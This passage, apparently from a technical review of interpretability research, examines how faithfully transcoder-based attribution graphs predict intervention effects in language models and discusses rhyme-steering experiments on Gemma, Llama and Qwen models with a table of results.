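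Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. Both can happen because an error in size can grow without limit while the direction stays the same. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a change of the right length gives a normalised error of 0.4, a change of twice that length gives 1.8, and a change of five times that length gives 18.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. If a perturbation doubles the length of a residual stream vector, the original model scales it back, but the local replacement model still divides by the old length and passes on an input twice as large. Freezing normalisation in the original model too would test this explanation. Frozen normalisation wouldn't explain why larger dictionaries are worse, unless their features also amplify the perturbation more. Larger dictionaries may also have more room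 for features that memorise particular training text, as in Olah's example, but nobody has tested this on 18L.

PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs' normalised error was lower than CLTs' one layer after the intervention, but grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths. For this comparison, they scaled each perturbation to change layer 6 by a constant proportion, because the normalised error depends on the perturbation's size. On this evidence, the skipped step in the toy model doesn't make CLTs clearly less faithful than PLTs on a real network, though an average over many features could easily hide individual skipped steps.

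### Why case studies look better

Many case studies have confirmed attribution graphs with interventions despite the decay over layers, but their tests were more lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of related features, checked only whether effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer range that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations because setting them to zero changed too little.

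The sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a typical success. The graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rest of the calculation, but it didn't predict the exact answer.

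These tests have one advantage over comparing outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers manipulate the transcoder's features but measure the effects in the original model. A transcoder that misrepresents the original model's computation will therefore tend to predict effects that don't occur.

### Ablation effects and graph influence

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether an attribution graph predicts which interventions most affect the model's output. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature one at a time and measured the KL divergence from the unperturbed model. A feature's influence on the output, counting all paths through the graph, predicted this divergence best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

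For pairs of features, they then compared the graph's influence of the earlier feature on the later one with the relative change in the later feature's activation after they ablated the earlier one. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so a graph that ranked every effect correctly but made each one ten times too large would still score 1. Influence is an absolute quantity, so the test also ignored whether effects were positive or negative. The result is therefore decent evidence that graphs identify which features matter to each other, but it gives little information about how well they predict the size of an effect and none about how well they predict its direction.

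Part of the agreement also follows from the set-up. To ablate a CLT feature, the researchers removed its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, held those outputs fixed, and ran the rest of the network normally. This method, which they call constrained patching, avoids counting an effect twice. Without it, removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 could change layer 3's output before the feature's contribution at layer 3 was removed as well.

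With attention frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B is the change in A times a fixed weight, and the graph's edge is calculated from that same weight. Ameisen and colleagues say that an experiment is therefore almost certain to confirm a direct edge, and certain to do so if the intervention range ends at the layer where B reads its input. The real test is whether the indirect effects match. Suppose that in the graph A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C and the word's probability also fall depends on the original model's MLP layers, which might compensate through components that were inactive before.

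The range for the 0.72 figure covered the ablated feature's layer and the next two, so for some pairs the predicted and measured effects probably had little chance to differ. Reporting the correlation separately for pairs many layers apart would show how well the graph predicts indirect effects. Freezing attention would still exclude any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends, a limit that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also notes for its exact direct effects.

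*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reported a larger test on graphs built from sparse autoencoders, comparing edge weights with the effects of 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations. The signs matched in almost every case, but the test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. The correlation between edge weights and effects fell as conversations got longer, probably because the edges leave out indirect effects, which accumulated.

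### Steering rhymes in open models

Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that the model plans rhymes. In a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active on the newline before the second line. Researchers changed the rhyme by suppressing these features and injecting one for another word, but this worked only at that newline.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with open CLTs. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word. At every token position and at eight strengths, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, injected one for a different rhyme, and measured the probability of the injected word. These were the best results:

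| Model | CLT | Natural rhyme | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426K features | -out | 0.000000048 | 0.482 | about 10 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524K | -ee | 0.0000011 | 0.853 | about 806,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16K per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20K per layer | -teen | 0.000000029 | 0.0000045 | 157 |
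| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20K per layer | -teen | 0.00000011 | 0.0000018 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20K per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20K per layer | -ation | 0.00000021 | 0.00000082 | 3.8 |

Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. The table as a whole can't establish this, because Gemma and Llama appear only with mntss transcoders and Qwen only with BlueLightAI's. The two -ation rows for Qwen3-0.6B are better evidence. With the same model and target word, changing the transcoder changed the final probability by a factor of about 6,000. Changing the model from 0.6B to 1.7B, with the same type of transcoder, changed the ratio by at most a factor of 10.

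The choice of feature mattered just as much. With the 16K transcoder, injecting the top feature for the rhyme group gave a ratio of 3.5, while injecting the feature closest to the target word gave 33,860. A weak steering effect may therefore mean only that the researcher picked a poor feature or transcoder.

A strong effect can also mislead, because steering can change the output even if the original model never uses the steered features at that position. The intervention worked at the last token in six cases and one token earlier in the seventh, and never at a newline. In all seven cases, the steering features were inactive at the last token, so "suppressing" them there removed nothing and only pushed the residual stream away from certain words. Randomly chosen features also tended to raise their own preferred words most at the last token, though far less strongly.

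The transcoders could have caused the failure at the newline, so Jacopin also tested Gemma 2 2B without them. He replaced the model's whole state at the newline with its state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The model probably doesn't store its rhyme at that newline, at least on these prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, may still do so.

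### Absolute probabilities beside ratios

Jacopin recommends reporting the probability before and after an intervention, along with a measure of what the model writes. One word in the table rose to 157 times its starting probability but reached only 0.0000045, at which a model would sample it about once in 220,000 attempts. Some random features and directions, used as controls, raised common target words to between 10 and 200 times their starting probability, yet no target exceeded 0.00007. Judged by ratios alone, some of these controls would have looked like successful steering.

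Measurements of generated text can also mislead. In another experiment, Jacopin steered Gemma at the newline and let it write the whole next line. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but the intervention had also made the injected word the first word of 703 lines, and some of those lines ended with the same word or a rhyme for it. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0.
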